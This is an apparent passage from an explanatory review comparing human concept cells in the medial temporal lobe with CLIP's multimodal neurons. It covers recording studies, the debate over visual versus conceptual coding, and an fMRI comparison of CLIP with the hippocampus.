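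Concept cells can change what they respond to while researchers are recording from them. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews an experiment in which patients learned to connect pairs of previously unrelated subjects. Some neurons that had responded to one subject began to respond to the other. In about half of these cases, the new response was as fast as the old one, which suggests that the cell itself had become tuned to the second subject and wasn't responding just because the patient was reminded of the first. CLIP also learns associations, but only during training. Its weights then stay fixed unless someone trains or edits it again.

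Concept cells can have quite specific associations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. A neuron that responded to the topic of those films, as CLIP's neurons seem to respond to topics in captions, should also respond to Stallone, who plays Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think the cell reflects the patient's own experience, which is plausible but hard to check for a single cell.

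*The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a 2026 conference poster, describes an attempt to watch concept cells develop. Researchers record from patients' neurons while the patients learn, over several days, to sort cartoon monsters into two families.

Many neuroscientists believe that concept cells help store memories of events. Niediek and colleagues tested this with short stories made from pictures that had activated a patient's neurons. Patients memorised the order of 6 to 12 pictures and then recalled it. In the hippocampus and amygdala, the cells fired more during the five seconds before their preferred picture reappeared, while the patient was trying to name it with nothing to look at. During deep sleep that night, cells for different parts of the story became active together again, though not in the order of the story. The cells had responded to the same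 people or things before the patients learned the story, so learning it did not create the cells' preferences.

CLIP has no equivalent of concept cells firing during recall, because its image encoder processes one picture and then stops. It has no memory of earlier pictures and no activity without an input. The blank-image test comes closest, but in that test the researchers raise the neuron's activation themselves.

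A concept cell's response to a picture can also depend on the question a person is trying to answer, whereas a CLIP neuron's can't. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) describes patients who compared two pictures shown one after the other, for example to decide which object was bigger. One cell responded most strongly to a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare them, the cell fired again during the strawberry, about 0.4 seconds later than it would have for a tie. It didn't do so when the patient only had to count red crosses on the screen. Of 61 concept neurons, 33 behaved this way.

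The surrounding story seems to matter less. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), placed the same person or place in two different stories and found that nearly all neurons responded similarly in both. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), found that the brain largely uses different neurons for content and context. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 were sensitive to the picture and 200 to the context, which in their task was the comparison the patient had to make.

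Concept cells also differ from CLIP's multimodal neurons in function. They seem to be more important for remembering things than for recognising them, while CLIP's neurons are part of how the model recognises things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. The patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of the region, but he performed about as well as other people on perceptual tasks. In CLIP's ResNets, all the information about a picture in the model's output passes through the layer that holds the multimodal neurons.

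### Visual features or concepts

Researchers have recently disagreed about whether neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to what a person means to the patient or to what the person looks like. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues showed patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. They passed the photographs through VGG-16, a network trained to recognise faces, and used its activations to place each photograph on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together.

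For each neuron, the team marked how strongly it fired for each photograph and smoothed the results into a continuous map. They then shuffled the neuron's responses among the photographs 1,000 times. They counted any area with significantly more firing in the real map than in the shuffled ones as the neuron's tuning region. The researchers call this region-based feature coding, because the neuron responds to whatever falls within one region of the map.

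Of 1,577 neurons, 155 distinguished between celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one. For 42 of the 102, all the preferred celebrities fell within the same region of the network's representation space, meaning they were similar in appearance by the network's measure. To test whether the celebrities were also connected in the patients' minds, the team asked some patients to rate how closely related each pair was. Of the 62 neurons the team could classify this way, 16 preferred celebrities who were unusually similar only in appearance, 6 preferred celebrities who were only unusually closely related, 21 preferred celebrities who were both, and 19 preferred celebrities who were neither.

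Appearance and association are hard to separate, because patients tended to rate similar-looking celebrities as more closely related (an average correlation of 0.40). The team therefore tested photographs of people whom the patients had never seen. For 26 neurons, some of these strangers fell within the tuning region found with celebrities, and the neurons fired slightly more for them than for other strangers. Learned associations can't explain this result, since the patients knew nothing about the strangers.

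Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that each photograph appeared only once and that the threshold for a response was low, so many of the responses could be false positives. They describe the tuning regions as arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. They also argue that the neurons responded too late for visual perception, and that relationships between the people could still explain the results.

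The objection about false positives is partly right, because chance could account for about a third of the 155 neurons that the team found. To count, a neuron's firing had to differ between celebrities at the 5% level, and its response to at least one celebrity had to be two standard deviations above its average for all of them. If no neuron were selective, about 79 of the 1,577 would pass the first test by chance. The second test would remove only about a third of these, because the highest of 50 random values is usually more than two standard deviations above the average (assuming a bell curve). That leaves roughly 50 false positives.

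The objection about timing is weaker. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a delay of 438 milliseconds, but that was the delay for neurons that responded to only one celebrity. Neurons that responded to several similar-looking celebrities took 264 milliseconds, compared with 387 for those that followed conceptual associations. One would expect this order if the brain processes appearance first.

The same group has since extended its account to objects. Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, found tuning regions for 89 of 874 neurons. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture from the category "apple". The picture showed apples in an indoor scene, and the network had placed it among the chairs. The neuron thus responded to the appearance of the whole picture rather than its category.

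In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the map by combining electrode recordings from the patients' visual cortex with features from a network. Of 928 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 106 had a tuning region on the map. The objects within a region were similar in appearance and meaning, so this version conflicts less with a conceptual code than the debate about faces suggests.

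None of these experiments used written names, which would separate the two accounts more clearly. The letters of "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face, and training a network only on faces would not teach it to place them together. A tuning region on such a map can't explain why the Halle Berry cell, or the 86 concept cells in the sleep study, responded to a name. However, many selective neurons don't respond to names, and the visual account may explain those better. The medial temporal lobe could contain both kinds, as suggested by the mixture of visual and conceptual neurons that Cao and colleagues reported.

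CLIP's neurons show that visual and conceptual accounts of a neuron's responses need not exclude each other. The Spider-Man neuron receives only visual input, yet it responds to both the costume and the written word because captions linked the two during training. Whether a neuron appears visual or conceptual therefore depends partly on which model is used to map the similarity between images. A map built from CLIP's embeddings might place a face closer to its written name than a map built from VGG-16 would.

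### Comparing CLIP with the hippocampus

*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP resembles the hippocampus more than models trained only on images do. The study used existing fMRI scans, which measure brain activity indirectly through blood flow, from five people who had viewed each of 50 ImageNet pictures 35 times.

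Like the Flowers team, they used representational similarity analysis. For each of the 1,225 pairs of pictures, they calculated how much the patterns of activity for the two pictures differed, both in a person's hippocampus and in a model. They then correlated the differences in the hippocampus with those in the model.

The hippocampus gave almost no reliable signal. Different people's lists should correlate if they reflect the pictures and not noise, but the average correlation (the noise ceiling) was −0.012, no different from zero. The team therefore kept only the 30 voxels (small cubes of the scan) with the strongest responses, where the correlation between people was above chance.

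With these voxels, CLIP's advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 was not statistically significant. The team then compared a group of multimodal models with eight image-only models and three language models. The multimodal group consisted of CLIP's image encoder and three other models trained on images or video together with text, and in one case sound. In the hippocampus, the multimodal group matched the brain patterns significantly better than either of the other groups (p < 0.05), and its average correlation reached the noise ceiling.

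The models reached the ceiling, which means that they matched a person's brain patterns about as well as other people's did. This is less impressive than it sounds because people's patterns barely agreed in that region. The grouped comparison also treats similar models tested on the same five brains as separate pieces of evidence. It supports an advantage for multimodal training in general, but not for CLIP in particular.

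The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the advantage. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, but two of the other multimodal models learned from MS-COCO, a much smaller collection, and one of the image-only models learned from a larger version of ImageNet. But the advantage was significant in the fusiform area, a part of the visual cortex, as well as in the hippocampus, so it may have little to do with concept cells.

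Brain scans are poorly suited to detecting concept cells. A voxel contains many neurons, and neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that this hides their individual responses at the level of a whole population. The 50 pictures also showed ordinary objects rather than written names, so the experiment didn't test the response that CLIP's neurons and concept cells have in common.

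No later study appears to have compared CLIP directly with single human neurons. Cao and colleagues compared neurons with networks trained to recognise faces or objects. Their recordings of more than a thousand neurons responding to 500 photographs of celebrities would suit a first comparison with CLIP. Researchers could build the map from CLIP's embeddings and check whether it predicts a neuron's response to new photographs better than VGG-16's map does. Testing the link between faces and names would require new recordings from patients shown the same photographs, drawings and written names as CLIP.
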